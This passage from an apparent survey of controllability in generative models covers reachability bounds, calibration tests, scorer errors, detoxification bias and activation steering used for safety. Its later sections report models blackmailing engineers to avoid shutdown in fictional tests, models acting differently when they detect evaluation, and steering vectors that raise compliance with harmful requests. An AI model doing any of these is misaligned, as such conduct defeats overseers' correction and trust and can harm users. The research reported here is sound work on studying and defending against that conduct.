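A second bound gives the number k of starting points. The program estimates a reachable set for each one and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all k sets. An outcome that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of starting points will survive this with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^k$. If ε is the tolerated overstatement of the controllable set and $\delta_C$ the accepted chance of exceeding it, then

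$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta)^k$, because all k reachable sets have to be right as well.

The bounds require no assumptions about how the model works. In a check on a language model with 4 billion parameters, the formula gave 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough, so it is cautious but not extremely wasteful. The computation needed rises quickly when a study tracks many attributes at high precision, because N grows. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a coarser scorer in such cases, such as one that only sorts outputs into safe and unsafe.

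### A worked example with two outcomes

For a safe-or-unsafe scorer, N = 2. Suppose a developer wants to detect any outcome that at least 1% of the permitted inputs produce, so p = 0.01, and accepts a 0.1% chance of error per starting point, so δ = 0.001. Then

$$m \ge \frac{\log(0.0005)}{\log(0.99)} \approx 756.3,$$

which means 757 samples. With α = 0.1 and ε = $\delta_C$ = 0.05,

$$k \ge \frac{\log(0.0025)}{\log(0.9)} \approx 56.9,$$

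which means 57 starting points. The whole test takes 57 × 757, or about 43,000 samples, and its confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or roughly 90%.

Outcomes rarer than p fall outside the guarantee. If one input in a thousand leads to an unsafe reply, there is a 47% chance that none of the 757 samples from a given starting point will contain one. Lowering p to 0.001 would raise the total to about 433,000 samples, and a model with millions of users would still produce many unsafe replies rarer than that.

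The controllable set can also miss unsafe replies, because it keeps only outcomes that are reachable from nearly all starting points. An unsafe reply that follows half of all starting points would normally be excluded, so a developer has to check each reachable set separately. The standard for safe replies is very low, since "safe" enters the estimated set if just one of the 757 replies from each starting point is safe.

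The guarantee also applies only to the inputs, starting points and scorer that the developer chose, and Cheng and colleagues state that it does not transfer to others. Amo Alonso, who co-wrote *GenCtrl*, and Pavone propose such certificates as a tool for regulators, partly because, they write, the certificates hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The proof does work for any distribution of prompts, but each certificate describes only the distribution that someone sampled, and a person deliberately trying to elicit harmful output will not draw prompts from it.

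### Formality, word length and object counts

Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening written by another model. After every miss, the program reported whether the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured values. The researchers set p at 0.05, so they ignored outcomes that fewer than one in twenty requests produced.

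Without examples in the prompt, no model was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

The examples helped because they gave the model information about the scorer's scale, which it otherwise almost entirely lacked. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality. It adapted the example labelled 25%, "Wow I'm so tired", into "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. Its next attempt, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24%. Nobody has a natural sense of what 25% formal means, so calibration without examples is poor partly because the request is underspecified.

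Feedback didn't reliably close the gap either. The models often overshot the target after a correction. In another conversation, the target was 96.31% and Qwen3-4B scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and finally went back to "at once". The score stayed above 99.6%.

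In Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, the controllable share of the range kept growing with model size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random results. The study included no larger language models, so it doesn't show how today's leading models would do.

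Success on one attribute was also a poor predictor of success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality, but when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, it covered only 7% of the range and tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range for average word length.

Cheng and colleagues asked image models for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, across 80 object categories. The best model, FLUX-s, generally produced more objects when more were requested, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects. Location was harder to control, as the models tended to put objects in the centre even when the prompt specified a corner. FLUX-s reached all five requested positions, but its accuracy was far from perfect.

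Counting remains difficult for newer image models. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Performance fell sharply as the number rose, and every system was weak above 50. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model, produced exactly the requested number in about 14% of 144 images. The automatic counter behind that figure agreed with people on only 55% of the model's pictures and usually counted too few objects, so the true rate could be quite different.

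### Why optimised prompts reach further

Language models look far more controllable in an earlier study, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took 5,000 fragments of 8 to 32 tokens from a standard collection of encyclopedia articles. For each fragment, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before it, would make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. They tested Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion parameters and a Llama model with 7 billion.

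The token that came next in the article was reachable more than 97% of the time. In a smaller test, the researchers targeted each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, and at least 85% were reachable. When they chose targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, the figure for the smaller Falcon model fell to 46%. Still, four or fewer prompt tokens sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

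These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' because the two studies differed in both the outputs they tried to control and the inputs they allowed. Bhargava and colleagues needed to control only one token, whereas formality is a property of a whole text. Cheng and colleagues' inputs were plain requests of the kind a person would type, while Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string, including gibberish, and used the model's gradients to search for one that worked. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. A string that works for one fragment and one target may be almost unique among them, and the probability of drawing it at random would then be far below any practical p.

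Search can therefore reach some outputs that users cannot get by asking for them. But it has to start again for every fragment and every target. Calibration also requires a rule for getting from a request to a result, which search does not give the user.

When the search fails, a suitable prompt may still exist. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) accordingly describes optimised prompts as giving a lower bound on the reachable set, while theory supplies an upper bound. Bhargava and colleagues proved such an upper bound for a single self-attention layer of a transformer. They take the layer's output when it receives only the given text, and measure the part $Y_\perp$ that is perpendicular to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can reach that output if, at any token position,

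$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\gamma,$$

where γ now stands for a number that depends on the layer's weights, the given text and the largest permitted size of the token vectors. The prompt has to cancel the perpendicular part, and each extra token can cancel only so much more. The theorem covers one layer, so it doesn't show which outputs are out of reach for a complete language model.

### Wrong amount or wrong attribute

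A model can miss a request by making too much or too little of the requested change, by making a change nobody asked for, or both. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of error. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treats a request as a move from one set of scores to another.

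Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.2 and a length of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 at the same length. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a length of 0.8. The total error is the straight-line distance to the target:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32.$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested movement, here 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side effect is the error at right angles to the requested direction divided by the size of the movement the model made, here 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

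Chang and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 on 2,048 such requests, which used words like "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. The scoring grouped the results to match. In the Llama 3.1 family, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects hardly improved with size and were still 0.718 in the largest Llama model, about the same as in the example above. When asked only to make a text harder to read, that model also tended to make it more formal. It had more trouble making text harder but less formal, or the reverse, than moving both in the same direction.

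The models could produce better answers than they usually gave in a single attempt. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote four versions and a program kept the one closest to the target, its median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 of GPT-4.1, the best model with a single attempt. But doubling the number of attempts never reduced the median error by more than 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then trained the small Llama model to reduce the error directly, in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for picking the best of 128 attempts from the untrained model. The improvement came from calibration. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the untrained model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

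### Reproducing a model's own output

These tests use scores as targets, but people usually have a particular picture or text in mind. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, compare what a user gets with the best output the user could have wanted, and split the shortfall in two:

$$r^*_X - r(\text{result}) = \underbrace{\bigl(r^*_X - r^*_S\bigr)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\bigl(r^*_S - r(\text{result})\bigr)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

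Here r is the user's satisfaction with an output, $r^*_X$ is its highest value over all possible outputs, and $r^*_S$ is its highest value over those the model can produce. If a perfect picture would score 10, the model's best possible picture would score 9, and the user ends up with a picture that scores 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. Steerability, in this sense, is how well a person can get a model to produce its best possible output. Metrics such as FID measure only producibility.

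To isolate the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate a picture, then showed it to a participant, who had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The model had already made the picture, so the producibility gap was zero. They tested ten image models: DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two Flux models, Ideogram 2 Turbo and Photon Flash. The study used 554 target pictures and 277 participants, and other people judged the results.

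The judges rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were "very satisfied" with only 10%. Practice helped little, as the fifth picture was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants' descriptions were only part of the problem. For 54% of first attempts, judges said the prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. In those cases, the user's description was reasonable but the model had not followed it.

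Vafa and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement came from learning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any results. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the participant's improvement when GPT-4o made as many attempts as the participant, and 87% when it made 20. Much of the participants' improvement may therefore have come from having several tries rather than from skilful revision. But the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" versions, which is sensible advice for almost any short prompt, so the blind rewrites' improvement wasn't due to luck alone.

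Copying one exact picture is harder than most real tasks, because someone who wants, for example, a portrait of a 70-year-old woman would accept thousands of different pictures. The same prompt also gives a different picture with each random seed, which sets the starting noise. Participants did not know which seed had produced the target, but letting them choose seeds made no significant difference. Restricting a Stable Diffusion model to a single seed made it easier to steer but reduced what it could produce, and in the extreme case a model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable but almost useless.

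A smaller study with 62 participants and 118 headlines covered five language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Gemini Flash. Participants saw a news headline and the model's rewrite of it, and had to get the model to produce the same rewrite again. Judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. However, the rules made the task artificially hard, because participants could not use words from the rewrite unless they also appeared in the original headline, whereas ordinary users can ask for any word they want.

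All fifteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow descriptions more closely. The recent counting tests suggest that image models still fall short on at least one easily stated kind of request.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues also tried a control that doesn't require the user to describe anything after the first prompt. The program makes small random changes to the starting noise and the encoded prompt, the numbers from which the model computes the image. It shows the user two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. This resembles moving through a GAN's latent space, except that the user judges each step by eye instead of naming a direction.

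They used reinforcement learning to set the size of the changes in each round, depending on whether the user had just accepted a suggestion. For training, they used a simulated user that always chose the picture closest to the target. They then compared the methods in a study with 500 participants, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gain below is the average rise in an automatic similarity score from the first picture to the last, and the other columns show how often the last picture was closer.

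| Method | Gain, varied pictures | Closer | Gain, tile patterns | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with trained step sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing pictures with trained step sizes produced more than twice the gain of rewriting prompts. Part of the advantage may come from letting users keep the current picture when the alternatives were worse. For people who rewrote prompts, the comparison used their last picture even when an earlier one was better. Choosing pictures this way also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Vafa and colleagues ran an older open model on their own server instead of using the commercial models from their first study.

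## Attribute scores and what they miss

Almost all published measurements of how well a control works come from an attribute scorer, often the same one used to build the control. Korbak and colleagues, for example, measured toxicity with the classifier that had tagged their training text. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 50 of a model's 100 sentences about potatoes as positive before steering and 90 after. This increase shows that the sentences have become more cheerful only if the classifier is accurate on ordinary text, stays accurate on text steered towards a high score, and has a "positive" label that roughly matches what the user means by "cheerful".

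A classifier's accuracy on ordinary text is easy to check and usually high. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested three sentiment classifiers on reviews with known labels and found them 86% to 95% accurate. But the least accurate one identified only 73% of the positive reviews, so it would miss many of a model's successes at writing positive text.

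Even unsteered text from a language model is harder to judge than text from the web. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared their own judgements with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments. They agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2.

### Twelve systems on one test

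Papers on text control tend to use their own prompts and classifier, which makes their results hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz therefore ran 12 systems under the same conditions. In September 2023 they searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found 110 that proposed a control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or the use of given keywords, but only ten of the 44 came with public code and a trained model. Lorandi and Belz dropped two of the ten because their topics didn't match the others. They kept the remaining eight and added CTRL and PPLM, which most of the selected papers used as baselines, and two prompted chat models.

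Every system continued the same prompts, which included 5,000 neutral openings from web text and 1,571 from short stories. The score is the share of texts classified as having the requested attribute, averaged over three classifiers. Guessing would give 50% for sentiment and 25% for topic, which has four options.

| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 92.6% | 84.3% |
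| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon (40 billion parameters), prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% |

The prompted models received a plain instruction here, and adding two worked examples made them worse. Both models date from 2023, so the study's conclusion that specialised systems beat prompting may not hold for current chat models. PPLM's topic score covers only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system, so it isn't comparable with GeDi's score over four topics.

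The DExperts figure probably doesn't measure DExperts, because Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists the method's control strength, α, as 0, which switches the control off. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a model without control would score about 50% whatever it wrote. Liu and colleagues used strengths of 3.2 and −3.2, and their published results on the neutral prompts average 95.4%.

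This affects the study's main finding, that most systems did worse than first reported. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight pairs of old and new scores from six systems, and the new score was lower in five. Prior CTG's sentiment score dropped from 99.7% to 91.6%, for example, but CAT-PAW's topic score rose from 49.1% to 76.5%. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31. Without DExperts, the new score was lower in four of seven pairs, the average change was a rise of 1.5 points, and the correlation was about 0.74. The study is good evidence that a published score can be wrong by more than ten points in either direction, but weaker evidence that authors generally overstate their results.

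The ranking of the systems could also change with the classifier. Two of the sentiment classifiers scored GeDi at 95.0% and 97.6%, and both scored Prior CTG at 92.8%. The third, which came from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, scored GeDi at 81.0% and Prior CTG at 92.3%. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one classifier's errors, but it can't remove an error that all three share, and the study used no human judges.

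Scores for several attributes at once depend on how researchers combine them. When a request names both a sentiment and a topic, most papers average the two success rates. A system that ignored the request would match the sentiment 50% of the time and the topic 25% of the time, for an average of 37.5%, but it would match both only 12.5% of the time. Prior CTG averaged 75.2% on such requests but matched both attributes only 53.9% of the time.

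Fluency scores can mislead too. On the sentiment task, Falcon's and PPLM's texts scored almost the same, 12.7 and 12.9, on a measure that corrects for rare words. Perplexity alone, at 1,911 for Falcon and 30 for PPLM, would suggest that Falcon wrote gibberish.

### A satisfied classifier and unreadable text

A control can satisfy its own classifier while the text shows almost nothing of the requested attributes. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, demonstrated this with a model that compresses a text into a short code and then generates text from the code. The code has a separate part $z_a$ for each attribute, such as sentiment or tense, and a small classifier $W_a$ predicts the attribute from that part. A user who wants a negative review in the past tense needs a suitable code but has no review to compress. Classifier inversion searches for one:

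$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_a \text{CE}(W_a z_a,\, c_a),$$

where $c_a$ is the requested value and the cross-entropy CE is small when the classifier gives that value a high probability.

Bing and Shao tried this on restaurant reviews with four attributes. Guessing would be right 42.5% of the time on average, and the texts generated by four models scored between 41.5% and 46.9%. The search had worked, since the built-in classifiers detected the requested attributes in the code. But a request for a negative review of a bar produced little more than the words "class", "Kids" and "Special", repeated.

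Nothing in the formula keeps the code close to those the generator trained on. The code of a real review lies about 1 unit from the average code, but the inverted codes lay 3.3 to 3.7 units away. This is the text equivalent of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues prevented by pulling each code back towards typical ones. A similar pull raised the smallest model's accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5%. A small network that predicted the average code for reviews with the requested attributes reached 67.7%.

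An outside classifier may not reveal the failure. In a further test with positive and negative reviews, one outside classifier scored the texts from inverted codes at 50%, which is chance, and another scored them at 91.6%. The texts were badly degraded, with a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for texts from the codes of real reviews. Bing and Shao blame the high score on the classifier's tendency to label degraded text as positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier correctly labelled 83% of the texts that were supposed to be negative. The texts probably kept some sentiment, in which case the classifier was partly right about the attribute, but its score didn't show that they were useless as reviews.

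### Detoxification and its favourite score

In 2020 and 2021, several groups tried to stop GPT-2 and similar models from producing insults, threats and slurs. Most used the same test and the same scorer, so their results show what can happen when a field optimizes for a single metric.

Gehman and colleagues built the test, RealToxicityPrompts, from 100,000 sentences of web text, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's scale. Scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more insulting. The researchers cut every sentence in half and had models continue the first half. A model fails on a prompt if at least one of its 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 failed on 88% of the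 toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

Even with a shared test and scorer, results for the same method varied widely. With PPLM, Gehman and colleagues cut the failure rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 17%. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, cut it from 44% to 25%, and Liu and colleagues found no real change from 52%. The groups steered different models with differently trained classifiers. Gehman and colleagues also drew only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, because it was so slow. If all the prompts were equally risky, an unsteered model that failed on 48% of them in 25 attempts would fail on only

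$$1 - (1 - 0.48)^{10/25} \approx 23\%$$

in ten. Real prompts differ in risk, which makes the drop smaller, but part of PPLM's apparent success may simply have come from having fewer chances to fail.

DExperts lowered the failure rate on harmless prompts to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for GeDi. Liu and colleagues also showed people pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from plain GPT-2. The judges rated DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic. The two results are compatible because the automatic failure rate depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the judges saw random ones, most of which were probably harmless. But a user who reads one continuation at a time would notice much less improvement than the failure rate suggests.

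Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents from the training text, steered the model with PPLM, and had a separate classifier screen up to four drafts of each output. Together, these measures reduced the failure rate on harmless prompts, as measured by Perspective API, from 44% to 1%. At least three people rated each text in a sample, and their ratings confirmed that the methods had reduced toxicity. After the strongest treatments, however, the raters judged that most of the texts Perspective API still scored as very likely toxic were harmless.

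Part of this happens because toxic texts become rarer, even if the scorer is as accurate as before. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 texts are toxic, and a scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic and 45 harmless texts, so two thirds of the flagged texts are toxic. If steering leaves only ten toxic texts, the scorer flags nine of them and about 50 harmless ones. After that, the score can fall much further only if the model stops writing harmless text that the scorer mistakes for toxic.

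### The people behind the false alarms

Some of that harmless text contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues looked at the model whose training text they had filtered most heavily, and found the word in about 30% of its continuations that still scored above 0.5.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how much detoxification damaged a model's command of language used by and about minorities. They used harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, the damage grew with the strength of control. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English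 tweets as on their equivalents before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

The crowdworkers who compared continuations also noticed the damage. They chose GeDi's text as the more on-topic one only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so those groups' names appear disproportionately in toxic text. A detoxifier then learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the abuse, much as a face generator learns to add glasses when it learns to increase age. Better labels would help but cost more, and Xu and colleagues judged the available methods for correcting biased data far from perfect.

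The same bias can distort the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most heavily filtered model with tweets in both dialects. By Perspective API's scores, the model failed on 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-Aligned ones. Human raters found almost no toxicity for either dialect, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated too few texts to show whether the dialects differed.

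A model's average loss, the standard measure of how well it predicts text, can also hide the cost. Suppose an output filter keeps every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filter can then make a text at most 1/ε times less likely, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by no more than

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that threw away 99% of texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 50-token text about an actress by at most ln(100)/50, or about 0.09. Welbl and colleagues measured rises of 0.09 to 0.13 for an output filter and warn that a filter can be unfair even when the rise is this small. Heavy filtering of the training text had a more visible effect, raising the average loss about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size.

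### Better on the test, no better in an audit

Developers now also try to control behaviour that no word-level classifier could detect, and often measure it with a set of test situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier placed models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The test could still count misbehaviour correctly in its own situations, but a better score no longer implied better behaviour elsewhere.

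A result from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) may help explain this. They trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Examples of good behaviour therefore don't determine what a model will do in situations the examples don't cover.

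Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked nothing like the test. Examples in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, they cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. The model couldn't have improved this way just by memorising answers to similar cases, so the results are stronger evidence of a general change. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but this is still a hypothesis.

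## Controls used as safeguards

Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour by retraining it. Developers can also try to make a model less harmful by changing its activations, using the same tools that make a sentence more cheerful. Failures are more serious when these tools are used for safety, because a user who gets a gloomy sentence can ask for another, but a single reply that encourages someone's delusions may do harm.

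### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It needs only a written description of the trait, from which it collects contrasting activations automatically, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

A developer can monitor fine-tuning by checking whether it has moved a model's activations along the vector. Subtracting the vector while the model writes suppresses the trait. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. For example, if the training data would move a model 3 units towards sycophancy and the added vector supplies 2 of them, the weights have to learn only the remaining unit, which is all that stays once the vector is removed. Inoculation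 prompting relies on similar reasoning but uses a request in the prompt instead of a vector.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or made-up answers raised the trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest strength tested, preventative steering held sycophancy to 28% in Llama 3.1, but only to 76% in the larger Qwen model, and hallucination never ended below 70%. Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed. The method therefore did little harm to capability, but it often left most of the trait in place.

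Subtracting the vector during generation brought both traits below 6%. However, the researchers tested this on the original models, without the bad fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that subtraction is the better remedy.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the model can still play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded their activations. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for fully played roles from the average activations when the model answered as itself. The model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how far it is from its usual character.

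In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further a model was from the assistant end after one turn, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer on the next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, the program changes each activation h to

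$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2, an activation of (1, 0.5) has a dot product of 1 with v. This is 1 below τ, so the program adds one unit of v and gets (1.6, 1.3), whose dot product with v is 2. An activation of (3, 1) already has a dot product of 2.6, so the program leaves it unchanged. The "cap" therefore sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations are.

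Lu and colleagues set the cap's threshold, τ, at the 25th percentile of the values in their recorded responses. They applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3, because capping a single layer had too little effect. On 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly.

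Without the cap, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of them successful. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works.

The cap also helped in conversations where nobody was trying to cause harm. Without it, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, the model treated them as signs of serious distress and suggested contacting other people. None of the models tested were frontier models or used step-by-step reasoning.

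The threshold may not carry over to other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for the same Qwen model. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two independent English versions of the axis had a cosine of 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activations in its ordinary character fell below the English threshold. A cap based on English would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in all of them, especially those with the least text on the web.

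The axis transferred across languages better than the threshold did. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant end of the axis cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts from 51% to 23%. At high strengths, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis.

### Steering in pre-release tests

Developers also steer models to check whether their safety tests can be trusted. Language models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, created a harmless version of this problem by training a model to add a certain kind of note to its Python code more often when it was being tested. Steering the model against awareness of the test made it write code as it did in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before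 this training, so an evaluator could have built it without knowing what behaviour to look for.

Anthropic uses the technique on its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers their pre-release testing, reports that steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The report also describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibiting such representations in an earlier test made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

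Such tests matter more as awareness of testing becomes more common. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found this awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to the post, the system card gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

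Steering also nearly became a safeguard in a public product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with building rival frontier models. The announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors among the possible methods. After an angry reaction, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model.

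### Harmful examples for safety classifiers

A classifier that detects harmful text is trained on harmful examples, which become scarcer as models become safer. Developers can produce more by steering a model towards bad behaviour in a setting where no user sees the output.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used steering to generate training data for classifiers of toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. For each behaviour, they built vectors from 128 pairs of examples and used them to generate bad responses. They trained classifiers with these responses in place of the original bad examples, and compared them with classifiers trained on responses from a model prompted to misbehave.

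Steered data gave a better classifier than prompted data for three of the four behaviours, but only 41 of the 136 combinations of settings beat prompting. Stronger steering made the bad behaviour more obvious and the responses less varied, and a classifier trained on near-identical examples may miss harmful text that looks different. Moderate strengths gave the best results. Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, for how clearly the responses show the behaviour, how coherent they are and how much they vary. This takes less work than training a classifier for every setting.

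### Harmless traits that weaken refusal

A steering vector meant to change a harmless trait can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited contrastive vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the most striking case, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering. Steering it towards self-awareness raised the rate to 42%, and adding simple adversarial prompts raised it to 80%.

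Most effects were smaller. Averaged over all vectors and strengths, steering changed the same model's compliance with harmful requests by 3 points for plain requests and by 16 to 21 points for requests with adversarial prompts. Some vectors made the models safer, by up to 50 points. The names of the traits did not reliably predict their effects. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AIs lowered harmful compliance.

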